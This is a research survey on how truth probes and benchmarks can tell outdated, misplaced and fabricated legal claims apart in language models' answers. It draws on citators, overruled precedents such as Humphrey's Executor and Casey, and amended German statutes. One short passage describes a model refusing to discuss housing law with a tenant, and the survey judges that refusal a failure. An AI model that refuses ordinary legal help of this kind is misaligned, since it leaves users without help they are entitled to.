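*GT-FENG* (Feng, 2026), a framework for checking answers about rules, defines correctness as a relation between an answer and an index, which consists of a quantity Q, a jurisdiction J, a time T and a definition D. An answer A is correct when A = G(Q, J, T, D), where G is the value the rule sets at that index. For example, the minimum age for buying alcohol in New York was 18 in 1980 and is 21 today.

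Even a perfect probe for this relation would give a low score to outdated, misplaced and fabricated answers alike. In Feng's example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered a question about Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, by giving 41% of the federal poverty level as Oklahoma's income limit for parents in July 2025. The figure was wrong, but it matches Iowa's current limit and two earlier Oklahoma figures.

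Feng proves that no procedure can identify the source of such an answer from the question, the answer and the records alone. Those three inputs are the same whether the model drew on Iowa's rule or on an old Oklahoma one, so the procedure gives the same output in both cases. If it names one source, it is wrong in one of them. The proof does not cover procedures that also use activations. Two wrong answers with the same value could have different activations, but experiments have to establish whether they do.

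### Matching a value to a place

Now suppose the prompt does name the place. Take two places and two values, with 21 correct in New York and 18 correct in England. Suppose also that the activation is just a sum, with one part that depends on the value and another that depends on the place. A linear probe's score before the sigmoid, w·h + b, is then also a sum. Write V₂₁ and V₁₈ for what the values contribute, and P_NY and P_E for what the places contribute. To classify all four pairings correctly, the probe must satisfy:

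V₂₁ + P_NY + b > 0 (21 in New York, true)

V₁₈ + P_E + b > 0 (18 in England, true)

V₁₈ + P_NY + b < 0 (18 in New York, false)

V₂₁ + P_E + b < 0 (21 in England, false)

Adding the two conditions for true pairings gives V₂₁ + V₁₈ + P_NY + P_E + 2b > 0. Adding the two for false pairings gives V₂₁ + V₁₈ + P_NY + P_E + 2b < 0. These cannot both hold, so the probe gets at most three pairings right. It gets three right with V₂₁ = 1, P_NY = 1, V₁₈ = P_E = 0 and b = −1.5. The scores are then 0.5 for 21 in New York, −1.5 for 18 in England and −0.5 for each false pairing, so the only mistake is 18 in England.

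The AUROC here is 0.5, although an accuracy of 75% may suggest partial success. One true pairing scores 0.5, above both false ones, and the other scores −1.5, below both. The AUROC is 0.5 for every choice of weights, because the two true scores always have the same total as the two false ones. An experimenter who uses all four pairings should therefore report AUROC within each set of four as well as accuracy.

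This is a version of an old result about exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) credits Minsky and Papert (1969) with the criticism that a single-layer network cannot compute XOR. Ravfogel and colleagues add up inequalities in the same way for their toy model, using subjects such as "the capital city of France" instead of places and attributes such as "Paris" instead of ages.

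They also show that a model can get around this limit by dividing each activation by its length. Suppose one entry of the activation receives +1 from "21", −1 from "18", −1 from "New York" and +1 from "England". It is 0 for both true pairings, +2 for 21 in England and −2 for 18 in New York. The true pairings lie between the false ones, so no single threshold on this entry separates them. If a second entry is always 1, the activation has length 1 for a true pairing and √5, about 2.24, for a false one. After the division, the second entry is still 1 for true pairings but about 0.45 for false ones, so a linear probe can classify all four pairings correctly with a threshold on that entry.

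Language models perform a similar step, called layer normalisation, many times. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model in which a linear probe did no better than always guessing the more common class before normalisation, but separated true from false after it. The activation already contained the information needed for the comparison before normalisation, but a linear probe could read the result only once the model had computed it.

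Activations in large models are partly additive. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, generated 29,645 sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" and approximated the final-layer activation at the full stop as a sum of one part each for the subject, verb and object. On held-out sentences, the sum explained 71% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, 64% in OLMo-2-13B and 74% in GPT-OSS-20B. Interactions between words could account for some of the remaining variance, but that variance doesn't show that a model matches claims to places. Even if the sum explained 99% of the variance, a model might still do this matching, because the result of a match might take up very little of the variance.

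A probe with a hidden layer can classify the four pairings even from a purely additive activation, but it would then be doing the matching itself, using a table of laws learned from the labels. Experimenters can test for this by training the probe on forty US states and testing it on the other ten. A memorised table won't help with those ten, but the probe should still work on them if the model computes the match in a common format.

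Failure would be harder to interpret, because a model might encode truth nonlinearly or spread it across the network. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, whose probes read only the last token of the prompt, acknowledges both possibilities.

### Training examples from only one place

Even if the model computes the match, a probe may learn something else. Suppose every training sentence is about England. The labels "agrees with the law of the place named" and "agrees with English law" are then identical, so fitting a probe to either one gives the same probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* calls such complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing".

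The difference appears on sentences that give New York's age as 18 or 21. There, truth in New York and agreement with English law are opposite labels, so the probe's AUROCs against them add up to one. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for truth in New York has an AUROC of 0.9 for agreement with English law. The low AUROC would not show that the model lacked information about New York's law.

A toy network gives some reason to expect this outcome. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), linear probes could read both a simple feature and its XOR with another feature, but the largest weight was about 13 for the XOR and 4 for the simple feature. Researchers usually penalise large weights when they fit a probe, which favours the simple feature. In the drinking-age case, the simple feature is "agrees with English law", and its XOR with "is about New York" gives whether the stated age matches the place.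 A probe trained only on England should therefore tend to apply English answers to New York. Adding labelled New York sentences rules out the English-law reading, but a linear probe can fit the mixed set only if the activation contains more than the sum of a value term and a place term.

### Knowing of a change and forecasting one

A probe's truth score cannot register an event after the model's training cutoff unless the prompt contains news of it. For example, two histories could be identical until the cutoff, after which a football club sacks its coach in one and keeps him in the other. Training a model in the same way on the same text would produce the same weights in both. Without news in the prompt, the activations and the probe's score would also be the same. The score can only reflect earlier patterns, such as how often the club has changed coach, so it is a forecast.

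Elbadry and colleagues tested a simple forecast of this kind, which uses only dated records and no activations:

s = 1 − exp[−ρ(t − τ)]

Here ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff τ, and t is the date asked about. If a club changed coach six times in twelve years, ρ is 0.5, and two years after the cutoff s is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. New York changed its drinking age twice between 1980 and 2024, so s is about 0.09 two years after the cutoff. Their drift probe ranked facts better than this formula did, but its score is also only a forecast.

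A detector can have a high AUROC just by forecasting which kinds of facts tend to change. Suppose 80 of 100 coaching jobs change hands after the cutoff, but only 10 of 100 companies change owners. A detector that gives every coaching job one score and every company ownership a lower one has an AUROC of about 0.85. Among the coaching jobs alone, its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives the coaches who left the same score as those who stayed.

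To separate knowledge from forecasting, experimenters can compare facts that were equally likely to change as of the training cutoff, such as who holds the job among coaches with similar records, contracts and time in the post. Within such a group, a probe should do no better than chance at identifying unscheduled changes after the cutoff, but it can do better on changes before the cutoff because the training text may report them. If the experimenter adds a news report of a coach's sacking to the prompt and the model takes it in, a probe for change should give that coach a higher score.

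Two things complicate this test. First, some changes are scheduled, such as the end of a governor's final term, so a model may predict them almost perfectly. Second, cutoffs are imprecise. Elbadry and colleagues treat a cutoff as a range of dates, and in one check they discarded training facts whose label depended on where in that range the cutoff fell. Experimenters can likewise leave out changes close to the stated cutoff, since some training text may mention them.

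Without today's date in the prompt, a model gives a claim the same score one year after its cutoff as five years after, although far more facts will have changed after five years. Even with the date, forecasts are least useful for changes that break with the past. If a higher court overrules a decision that has stood for fifty years, and does so after the cutoff, a score that estimates the chance of change from the decision's history will probably be low on the day of the ruling.

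## How citators and dated legal records track lost authority

On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court overruled its 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. That decision had upheld a law that lets the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, an antitrust and consumer protection agency, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the Court now holds that this limit violates the separation of powers, so the president can dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will.

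The text of the 1935 opinion has not changed, so someone who reads only that opinion will find a clearly stated rule that courts no longer apply. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, judges generally follow earlier decisions on the same point, and lower courts must follow higher ones. Lawyers therefore need to check how later courts have treated a decision before they rely on it. They use a citator, a service that records this treatment. *Yellow Flag Fever* (Kirschenfeld, 2016) traces the idea to the early nineteenth century, when the American judge Joseph Story suggested marking tables of cases with letters such as D for "doubted" and O for "overruled".

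### What a citator records

The best-known US citators are Shepard's on Lexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law. For any decision, a citator lists the later cases that cite it, with the court and date of each, and labels any negative treatment by a later court. Publishers summarize a decision's separate points of law in short headnotes, which help researchers find the citing cases on a particular point.

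The table gives the main labels. The definitions of the middle four follow Shepard's. KeyCite uses "declined to follow" without defining it, so its definition here comes from Kirschenfeld.

| Label | What the later court did | Usual effect on the earlier decision |
|---|---|---|
| Overruled | Declared that courts should no longer follow it | It loses its authority |
| Overruled in part | Nullified one or more parts of it | The other parts survive |
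| Questioned | Doubted that it is still valid, because of a later ruling or statute | It may already have lost authority |
| Criticized | Disagreed with its reasoning or result | None, if the later court has no power over it |
| Distinguished | Found that the facts differ or call for a different application of the law | None for cases like the original |
| Declined to follow | Chose not to accept it as authority | None in other courts |

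A coloured symbol beside the decision's name summarises these entries. Vanderbilt University's *1L Legal Research*, a guide for first-year law students, explains that a red flag in KeyCite means a decision is no longer good for at least one point of law. The decision may still be good for the point the student needs, so the guide recommends reading the later case before rejecting the earlier one.

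Some services also supply this information in machine-readable form. For example, a Midpage entry identifies the citing case and gives a category ("Negative", "Caution" or "Neutral"), a description of the treatment and a supporting quotation. A separate yes-or-no field records whether the citation is authoritative, as when a court cites its own earlier decision. Midpage lists citations from lower courts and other jurisdictions but does not analyse how they treat the decision.

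The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Mulhall v. Advance Security*, an equal-pay case, on 22 April 1994. In 2003, the court overruled it on one point in footnote 52 of *Manders v. Lee*. A trial court later cited *Mulhall* for a different point, with the standard note "overruled on other grounds".

Kirschenfeld looked up *Mulhall* in three citators around early 2015. KeyCite showed a yellow flag and 14 negative references, the most negative labelled "declined to follow". Shepard's showed a yellow triangle and eight negative references, and labelled the same citing case "criticized". Fastcase's Bad Law Bot, which searched opinions for standard phrases, found "overruled on other grounds". So neither of the two leading services had a most negative label that showed the Eleventh Circuit had overruled part of the decision. To cite *Mulhall* safely, a lawyer would have had to find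 and read the footnote in *Manders* and check which point it affected.

A decision can also lose authority in stages. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court weakened *Humphrey's Executor* during Donald Trump's first term by letting him dismiss the head of another independent agency. But the decision still protected FTC commissioners. After Trump dismissed one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025, a federal judge relied on it to reinstate her, and an appeals court agreed, the ABA Journal reports. The Supreme Court then overturned *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, the Court overrules it". A claim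 about the head of one agency could therefore become outdated years before the same claim about another.

Other treatments matter in only one place. In 1998 a federal trial court in Massachusetts rejected a wiretap-application test from *United States v. Dorfman*, a decision by a federal trial court in Illinois. The Massachusetts court had no power over Illinois courts, so its rejection did not change the decision's standing there. Someone who applied the *Dorfman* test in that Massachusetts case would have made a misplaced claim rather than an outdated one.

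### How reliable the labels are

Paul Hellyer published a large comparison of the three main citators in 2018, which Niedringhaus (2019) reviewed in *Is it a "Good" Case?* Hellyer studied 357 pairs of cases in which the later case cited the earlier one and at least one citator had labelled the treatment negative. All three citators labelled it negative in only 53 pairs (15%), and all three gave the same kind of negative treatment in about 11%.

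Some of this disagreement comes from false alarms, where one citator marks a harmless citation as negative. Hellyer therefore read the opinions to see how each later court had treated the earlier decision. Shepard's and KeyCite missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative relationships, and BCite over two thirds.

The omissions tended to involve unpublished decisions, which usually have little value as precedent. Wrong labels were a larger problem for all three citators. Hellyer's sample included four decisions that the US Supreme Court had later overruled. Each citator labelled at least one of these overrulings as something milder, and one did so for three of the four. Such mistakes can spread, because a citator that has missed an overruling may also mislabel later cases that mention it.

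These rates apply to citing relationships, not to whole decisions. If ten later cases treat a decision negatively and a citator misses three, it may still give the decision the right symbol. But Hellyer's sample left out any negative treatment that all three citators had missed, so the true rate of omissions could be higher. The services may also have improved since 2018. *Study Confirms Shepard’s® Delivers More Citation Research Analysis Than KeyCite®* (2025) is more recent, but it comes from LexisNexis, which sells Shepard's.

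To compare the wording of the labels, Kirschenfeld took 116 decisions with a yellow flag in KeyCite and looked up the most negative citing case in both KeyCite and Shepard's. The two services listed the same case for 31 decisions. Both labelled it "distinguished" for 12 of these, and their labels were nearly identical for two more. He read the opinions in the remaining 17 and found that the Shepard's label fitted 11, the KeyCite label fitted nine, and neither fitted two. The sample is small, and Kirschenfeld made the judgements himself, using his own definitions for KeyCite's labels because KeyCite had published none.

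One of the 17 was *Brandenburger v. Thompson* (1974), in which an appeals court let people who sued in the public interest recover their legal fees. The Supreme Court rejected that basis for awarding fees the next year in *Alyeska Pipeline*, a case about the Alaska oil pipeline. A later trial court listed *Brandenburger* among the decisions that had accepted it, then noted the Supreme Court's rejection. Shepard's correctly labeled *Brandenburger* "questioned", because a higher court had implicitly overruled it. KeyCite's label, "disagreed with", suggests instead that the trial court had a different opinion.

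Kirschenfeld concludes that a citator alone can't establish that a decision is bad law, and certainly not that it is good law. Researchers have tried using language models to assign citator labels. Whether a person or a model assigns a label, the task requires deciding what the later court did, which point of the earlier decision it affected, and whether the court had the power to do so.

### Was an overruled decision ever the law?

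Suppose somebody asks in December 2026 whether the president could lawfully have dismissed an FTC commissioner without cause in 2000. A lawyer in 2000 would have said no and cited *Humphrey's Executor*. The Supreme Court has since held that the Constitution forbids protecting commissioners from such dismissal, and the relevant words of the Constitution were the same in 2000. It is unclear whether the lawyer's answer was true then and later became false, or was false all along.

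Blackstone gave the classic argument for the second reading in *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765). On his account, which lawyers call the declaratory theory, the common law consists of the realm's established customs. Judges declare this law rather than make it, and their decisions are the best evidence of it. Later judges should normally follow those decisions, but they may depart from one that is plainly absurd or unjust. When they do, they declare that the earlier decision "was not law", rather than that it was bad law.

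If Blackstone is right, an overruled decision is like a mistaken scientific paper. People had good reason to believe it, but it was wrong from the start. A claim based on it was never true, so "formerly accepted" would be a better label than "outdated". The nineteenth-century legal philosopher John Austin called Blackstone's theory a "childish fiction". He thought judges make law. If so, a rule can be the law from the day a court adopts it until another court overrules it, just as a statute is the law until the legislature repeals it.

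Courts have to decide how far back an overruling reaches. Retroactive overruling applies the new rule to events before the ruling. Prospective overruling applies it only to later events and leaves the old rule in place for earlier ones.

English courts overrule retroactively. In the 1980s, the bank Kleinwort Benson made interest-rate swap agreements with several local councils. Both sides believed the agreements were valid, according to Hales's *Law of restitution*. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the UK, later held in another case that councils had no power to make such agreements, and the bank sued to recover what it had paid. In *Kleinwort Benson Ltd. v. Lincoln City Council* (1998), the Lords held by three to two that the bank could recover money it had paid under a mistake of law, even if it had followed the settled view of the time. Lord Browne-Wilkinson disagreed because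 he thought that a payer who follows settled law is not making a mistake, and that a later ruling can't create one.

The majority's position implies that "this agreement is valid" was false when the bank paid, while Browne-Wilkinson's treats the bank as having been right at the time. The UK Supreme Court (2020) has since reconsidered when the time limit for such lawsuits begins, and held that it starts once the claimant could reasonably have discovered that it had a worthwhile claim, which may be before a court settles the point.

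The House of Lords considered prospective overruling directly in 2005. In *Siebe Gorman v. Barclays Bank* (1979), a judge had held that a standard loan security form created a "fixed charge", which puts the lender ahead of most other creditors if the borrower becomes insolvent. Lenders used the form in countless agreements, according to the commentary *Re Spectrum Plus Ltd*. The Lords held in 2005 that the form created only a "floating charge", which ranks behind some of those creditors. They applied this to a security from 1997, even though the bank had relied on the 1979 decision.

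*Former HL decision in Siebe Gorman overruled* quotes Lord Nicholls on the main argument against prospective overruling, which is that courts exist to decide disputes according to the law, and a ruling that changes the law only for the future does what a legislature does. The Lords still did not rule out prospective overruling in an exceptional case.

US courts have changed their position on whether a new legal rule applies to earlier events. In *Great Northern Railway v. Sunburst Oil* (1932), the US Supreme Court allowed Montana's highest court to reject one of its own precedents for the future while still applying it to the case at hand. Justice Cardozo wrote that a state may treat overruled decisions as "law none the less for intermediate transactions". In *Linkletter v. Walker* (1965), the Supreme Court refused to apply a new rule against illegally seized evidence to a conviction that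 was already final, and for some years afterwards it decided case by case how far back new rules applied. It largely ended this practice with *Griffith v. Kentucky* (1987) for criminal cases and *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993) for civil ones. A new rule of federal law now applies to every case still open on ordinary appeal, even if the events happened before the rule was announced.

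A new ruling usually does not reopen closed cases. William Humphrey's executor sued for the salary that Humphrey lost when President Roosevelt dismissed him, and the 2026 ruling leaves that judgment in place. The old rule can therefore still determine who keeps the money in that 1930s dispute, even if a court would apply the new rule to a dispute that is still pending.

Prospective overruling supports labelling the lawyer's answer from 2000 "once true", because the old rule still governs events in 2000. The declaratory theory supports "never true". If the overruling is retroactive and we reject the declaratory theory, the answer was right by the law of 2000, but a court now deciding an open case about events in 2000 would treat it as wrong. In MacFarlane's terms, the claim is then assessment-sensitive.

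For case law, "once binding" is a safer label than "once true" because it lets a labeller avoid taking sides. "In 2000, *Humphrey's Executor* was binding on lower federal courts" is true on all of these views, since even Blackstone thought that judges should normally follow precedent.

### When a rule is in force and when it is on record

Statutes rarely raise this difficulty, since nobody doubts that New York's drinking age was 19 in 1984. But a dated record of a statute needs two kinds of time, a distinction that *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (De Martim, 2026) borrows from database research. In-force time ("valid time" in database research) is the period when a rule has legal effect. Recording time ("transaction time") is the period when an official system contains a particular entry about the rule.

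Suppose a legal database recorded New York's change to a drinking age of 19 in July 1982 and its change to 21 in July 1985. These recording dates are made up for illustration, unlike the months in which the two ages took effect.

| Entry | Age | In force from | In force until | On record from | On record until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | December 1982 | No end date | July 1982 | July 1985 |
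| B | 19 | December 1982 | December 1985 | July 1985 | Still on record |
| C | 21 | December 1985 | No end date | July 1985 | Still on record |

To answer a question, we take the entries that were on record when it was asked and find the one in force on the date it concerns. If a shopkeeper asks in August 1985 what the age is now, entries B and C are on record, and B gives 19. If he asks what it will be in January 1986, C gives 21. If he had asked about January 1986 in June 1985, only A would have been on record, and its answer of 19 would have been wrong even though it matched the record at the time.

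A database with only one date per rule can't answer all of these questions. If it treats the recording date as the start of the new rule, it gives 21 from July 1985, five months too early. De Martim lists other cases where the two times differ, such as retroactive laws and corrections to the official text. He adds that even in-force time may need two dates, because a law can enter into force on one date and become applicable on another.

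A model's training cutoff works like a recording date. A model with an August 1985 cutoff could still have learned that the age would rise in December.

The same format shows the difference between prospective and retrospective overruling. Before 2005, an entry for the *Siebe Gorman* form would have read "fixed charge, in force from 1979, no end date". Prospective overruling would have ended that entry in 2005 and added a "floating charge" entry from then on. The Lords overruled retrospectively, so the corrected entry reads "floating charge" for the earlier period as well. Because the database also keeps the old entry and the time each was recorded, a historian can look up what lawyers believed in 1990, and a court can look up the law now held to have applied then.

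De Martim's main example is Article 6 of the Brazilian constitution, which lists social rights. The list dates from 1988, and amendments added housing in 2000, food in 2010, transport in 2015 and a basic-income provision in 2021. The constitution did not include a right to housing in 1999, but a search tool that ranks passages by similarity to a question about that year may return the current article, because the versions share most of their words. Amending laws also tend to give only the new wording, so reconstructing the text for a past date means applying the amendments in order.

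Courts can change what a law allows without any change to its wording. The Brazilian constitution has contained the same presumption of innocence since 1988. In 1991 the country's highest court held that a convicted person could begin a sentence after losing a first appeal. It reversed this in 2009, allowed it again in 2016, and returned to the 2009 position in 2019. The claim that a sentence can begin at that stage was therefore correct in 2000, incorrect in 2012, correct in 2017 and incorrect in 2020. A model that gave the right answer in 2020 could have learned it from the 2019 judgment or from an article written in 2010, before the last two changes.

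De Martim therefore proposes that a legal database store each amendment or ruling as a separate event, with its date, its authority and the provisions it affects. Fixed functions, such as "retrieve the version in force on date T", would then look up the law so that a model doesn't have to guess. He does not compare systems experimentally, and he acknowledges that legal experts would have to build and maintain the records. Implicit overruling is particularly hard to record because establishing that it happened may require legal interpretation. In such cases, he would have the database flag the doubt.

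### Judging each claim by its authority

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, apply similar distinctions to the answers that language models give about law. Researchers often measure a model's legal errors by counting citations to cases that don't exist. Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that they should ask whether the law supports each claim that could affect what the user does. They write this as a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, an authority a and a legal context k, which includes the jurisdiction, the court and the date. The relation holds when all of these conditions are met:

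- The authority exists.
- It supports the claim.
- It applies in the relevant jurisdiction and circumstances.
- It is current on the date in question.
- It has the status that the answer gives it, for example as a binding decision and not a dissent.

In one test question, a user asks whether the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) still governs constitutional challenges to abortion restrictions in 2026. One answer says yes and cites *Casey*. The case exists, concerns the right topic, and did set out that test, so a check for invented citations would pass the answer. But the answer is wrong for 2026 because the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022.

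In another example, a user who has lost a federal lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. A federal rule sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but the same rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The 30-day claim is false for this user even though the place and date are right. An index for legal claims therefore has to specify the kind of case, which the definition could include.

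Taranukhin and Shwartz separately assess whether the model responded sensibly. If a tenant asks how many days they have to file a claim over broken heating but doesn't say where they live, a good response explains the usual steps and asks for the location. Refusing to discuss housing law avoids a false statement but withholds help the model could safely give.

Taranukhin and Shwartz tried out their scheme by writing six questions, with three answers to each, and labelling the 42 claim-authority pairs in those answers. The exercise shows that people can apply the labels and that an answer can pass a citation check but fail the fuller test. It doesn't measure how often models fail, because no model wrote the answers. The researchers estimate that a set of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert work.

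Two features of the scheme limit its use for truth probes. First, a claim can be true even if the cited authority doesn't support it, as when a model gives the correct 60-day deadline but cites the wrong rule. A probe trained on these labels might therefore learn to detect bad citations instead of false claims. Second, one of the seven support labels, "out of scope", covers sources from the wrong place, date or type of proceeding. Separating outdated claims from those from the wrong jurisdiction therefore requires the record's jurisdiction and date fields.

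### Labelling statements for a probe

A probe dataset built from legal records should attach its labels to claims, not to whole decisions. The Eleventh Circuit overruled only one point in *Mulhall*, so if an experimenter labelled every sentence in the opinion "outdated", many of the labels would be wrong. Each record should include the point of law, the jurisdiction, the date asked about, the decision or statute that changed the rule, and the date of that change. The experimenter can then derive "outdated" or "misplaced" from these fields and revise a label when the law changes again. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend keeping the old item as a test for the old date and adding a new one for the new date.

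Because the text of an overruled decision doesn't change, the statement that the probe reads must contain the date and place. *Casey* could supply a set of four:

- "In 2021, US federal courts apply the undue-burden test to abortion restrictions" is true.
- The same sentence with "In 2023" is outdated.
- The 2021 sentence with "Canadian courts" is misplaced.
- The 2021 sentence with an invented "triple-burden test" is fabricated.

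These sentences describe what courts do, so their labels don't depend on whether *Casey* was ever a correct reading of the Constitution. An experimenter would need many such sets from different areas of law. Each set should have a counterpart about a still-binding decision from the same court and period. Otherwise, the probe could succeed by recognising old or famous cases.

The ruling also has to predate the model's training cutoff. Claude Fable 5's training data ends before June 2026, so an item about the overruling of *Humphrey's Executor* would test only forecasting. The *Casey* items instead test whether a model tracks a change that its training text almost certainly covers.

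Citators can supply candidates for such a dataset, but Hellyer's results suggest that experimenters should check the labels first. Suppose half the decisions in a test set are labelled "overruled" and half "still binding", and 10% of the labels in each half are wrong. A probe that classified every decision correctly would have a measured accuracy of only 90%. Its AUROC would also be 0.90 if it gave all the decisions that were actually overruled one score and all the others a lower one. An experimenter could mistake the label errors for errors by the probe.

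At least for the test set, a lawyer should read the later opinion and confirm which point of the earlier decision it affected. "Distinguished" should not count as a loss of authority, although citators list it among negative treatments. Decisions that a court may have implicitly overruled belong in a separate "unsettled" group, because experts could reasonably disagree about both the label and the date.

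## Tests of models on overruled cases and amended statutes

Lists of overruled decisions are a convenient source of test questions because the answers are already on record. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues gave four language models the names and citations of 279 US Supreme Court decisions that the Court later overruled, and asked for the year of each overruling. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They had to answer from memory, and only the exact year counted as correct.

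Asking when a decision was overruled implies that it was. Dahl and colleagues therefore also asked for the overruling year of decisions that the Court has never overruled, and counted any year given as an error. In a similar test, they asked about dissents that the named judges never wrote. The models generally did worse on the overruling question. Llama 2 rejected almost every false premise, but its answers in the dissent test often denied that a real case or judge existed, so the rejections did not reflect greater legal knowledge.

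The researchers also asked the models whether the two decisions agreed in each of 5,000 pairs that the citator Shepard's had labelled. The models were wrong about half the time, no better than guessing. Across all the questions with known answers, error rates ran from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, and every model overestimated how likely its answers were to be right. All four models are from 2023, so these rates are out of date. The pairing of true and false premises is still worth copying, because a model that gives an overruling year for every decision can look well informed if it is asked only about decisions that were overruled.

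### With the later opinion in the prompt

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, removed the need for memory. They took 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which a majority had explicitly overruled the earlier decision, and put the full text of the later case in the prompt. The median text has 17,607 words. For *Hohn v. United States* (1998), which overruled *House v. Mayo* (1945), they asked:

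- Which case did *Hohn* overrule?
- Did *Hohn* overrule *House*?
- Did *House* overrule *Hohn*?

For the yes-no questions, a model could answer "true", "false" or "unknown". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Name the overruled case | Confirm the overruling | Reject the reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 75.4 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 | 42.4 | 100 |
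| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5 | 6.4 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8 | 11.9 | 91.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.1 | 1.3 | 97.5 |

When asked to confirm a real overruling, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" for 131 of the 236 pairs. GPT-5 answered "unknown" for only three. But it answered "false" for 55, almost a quarter, even though it had been given the opinion that announced each overruling.

Rejecting the reversed order is much easier because the prompt gives the year of each case. A 1945 decision can't overrule a 1998 one, so the model can answer by comparing the years, without reading the opinion. To confirm that the later case overruled the earlier one, the model has to find the relevant passage among thousands of words, work out which earlier case it is about, and tell the Court's ruling from the concurring and dissenting opinions in the same file.

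The scoring also overstates the models' ability on the reversed question, since the right answer is always "false". A program that always answered "false" would score 100% on that question and 0% on confirming overrulings, an average of 50%. Qwen3 averages 49.4%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models apply simple logic about dates without understanding the opinions. That may be right, but to establish it the test would also need pairs in which the later case cites the earlier one without overruling it. Without such pairs, GPT-5's 75.4% shows how often it recognises a real overruling but not how often it would report one that never happened.

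When the models had to name the overruled case, some answers marked wrong were partly right. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two decisions, and an answer that named only one of them counted as wrong. Other wrong answers named a case that the opinion mentions but does not overrule. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave an answer in which a 1914 decision had overruled one from 1925, although models rarely accepted such an impossible order when the question stated it explicitly.

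GPT-5 named the right case for 82% of the overrulings since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of those before 1882. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell much less, from 75% to 65%. The oldest group contains only 17 pairs, so its figures are rough. Zhang and colleagues suggest the models have seen less nineteenth-century legal prose, which has a different vocabulary and citation style.

Courts also treat precedents in milder ways than overruling them. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested whether models could tell these treatments apart. They started from the decisions that Paul Hellyer read for his comparison of citators, dropped those on which experts might disagree, and found the text of the later case for 239 citing relationships. The prompt contained only the paragraphs of the later case that discuss the earlier decision. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best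 at sorting the treatments into five broad groups, with 79.1% correct, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did best with the 16 detailed labels, at 67.7%.

A program that always chose "limited or distinguished" would score 65%, because that group fits 156 of the 239 relationships. This makes the scores above less impressive. The important group for a lawyer is "invalidated", which includes overruled decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 21 of the 30 cases in that group. It also recognised only five of the ten harmless citations that a commercial citator had wrongly flagged as negative. Demir and Canbaz point out that nearly all the available labels were negative, which may have discouraged the model from choosing "neutral".

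### The old rule for new facts, and the new rule for old facts

Since 1 January 2025, a German tenant has been able to object to a notice of termination by email. Before then, the objection needed a handwritten signature. Someone who learned the law in 2024 would wrongly tell a tenant in February 2025 that an emailed objection is invalid, while someone who knows only today's law would wrongly say that one sent in December 2024 was valid.

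*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) measures both errors with questions based on dated versions of six German statutes, covering civil law, criminal procedure, tax, income tax, building and commerce. A language model looked for amendments that changed a right, deadline, amount or similar matter, and wrote short cases whose outcome depends on the version applied. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed 697 of these questions and accepted 312.

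In 115 of them, the facts fall after an amendment that took effect after November 2024, and so after the training cutoffs of the two models tested. In 113, the facts fall before an amendment, so the superseded rule gives the right answer. The remaining 84 also concern older facts but require several provisions, at least one of them in an earlier version. For example, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The statute then capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, so the company can't recover the full loss. The current cap for such a company is €1.5 million, and a model that applies it will wrongly conclude that the company can recover the full loss.

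The models answered in four settings: from memory, with web search, and with passages retrieved in two different ways from a database of dated statutes. In both retrieval settings, a program first found the date in the question and excluded every version not in force on that date. Then either the model picked provisions from the statute's table of contents, or the program selected them by numerically comparing the question with the text of each provision.

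Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, marked the answers. A legal expert independently marked 192 of them, and the two sets of marks agreed well. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of answers with a fully correct outcome, and the second is the percentage that fully applied the right version of the law.

| Facts and model | Memory | Web search | Dated statutes, by contents | Dated statutes, by similarity |
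|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the amendment: ChatGPT-5.1 | 40 / 14 | 47 / 17 | 83 / 73 | 83 / 75 |
| After the amendment: Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 / 5 | 63 / 56 | 83 / 71 | 87 / 70 |
| Before it, one provision: ChatGPT-5.2 | 50 / 35 | 47 / 45 | 73 / 48 | 73 / 56 |
| Before it, one provision: Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 / 15 | 64 / 63 | 81 / 68 | 79 / 73 |
| Before it, one provision: DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 / 12 | 40 / 15 | 44 / 47 | 50 / 48 |
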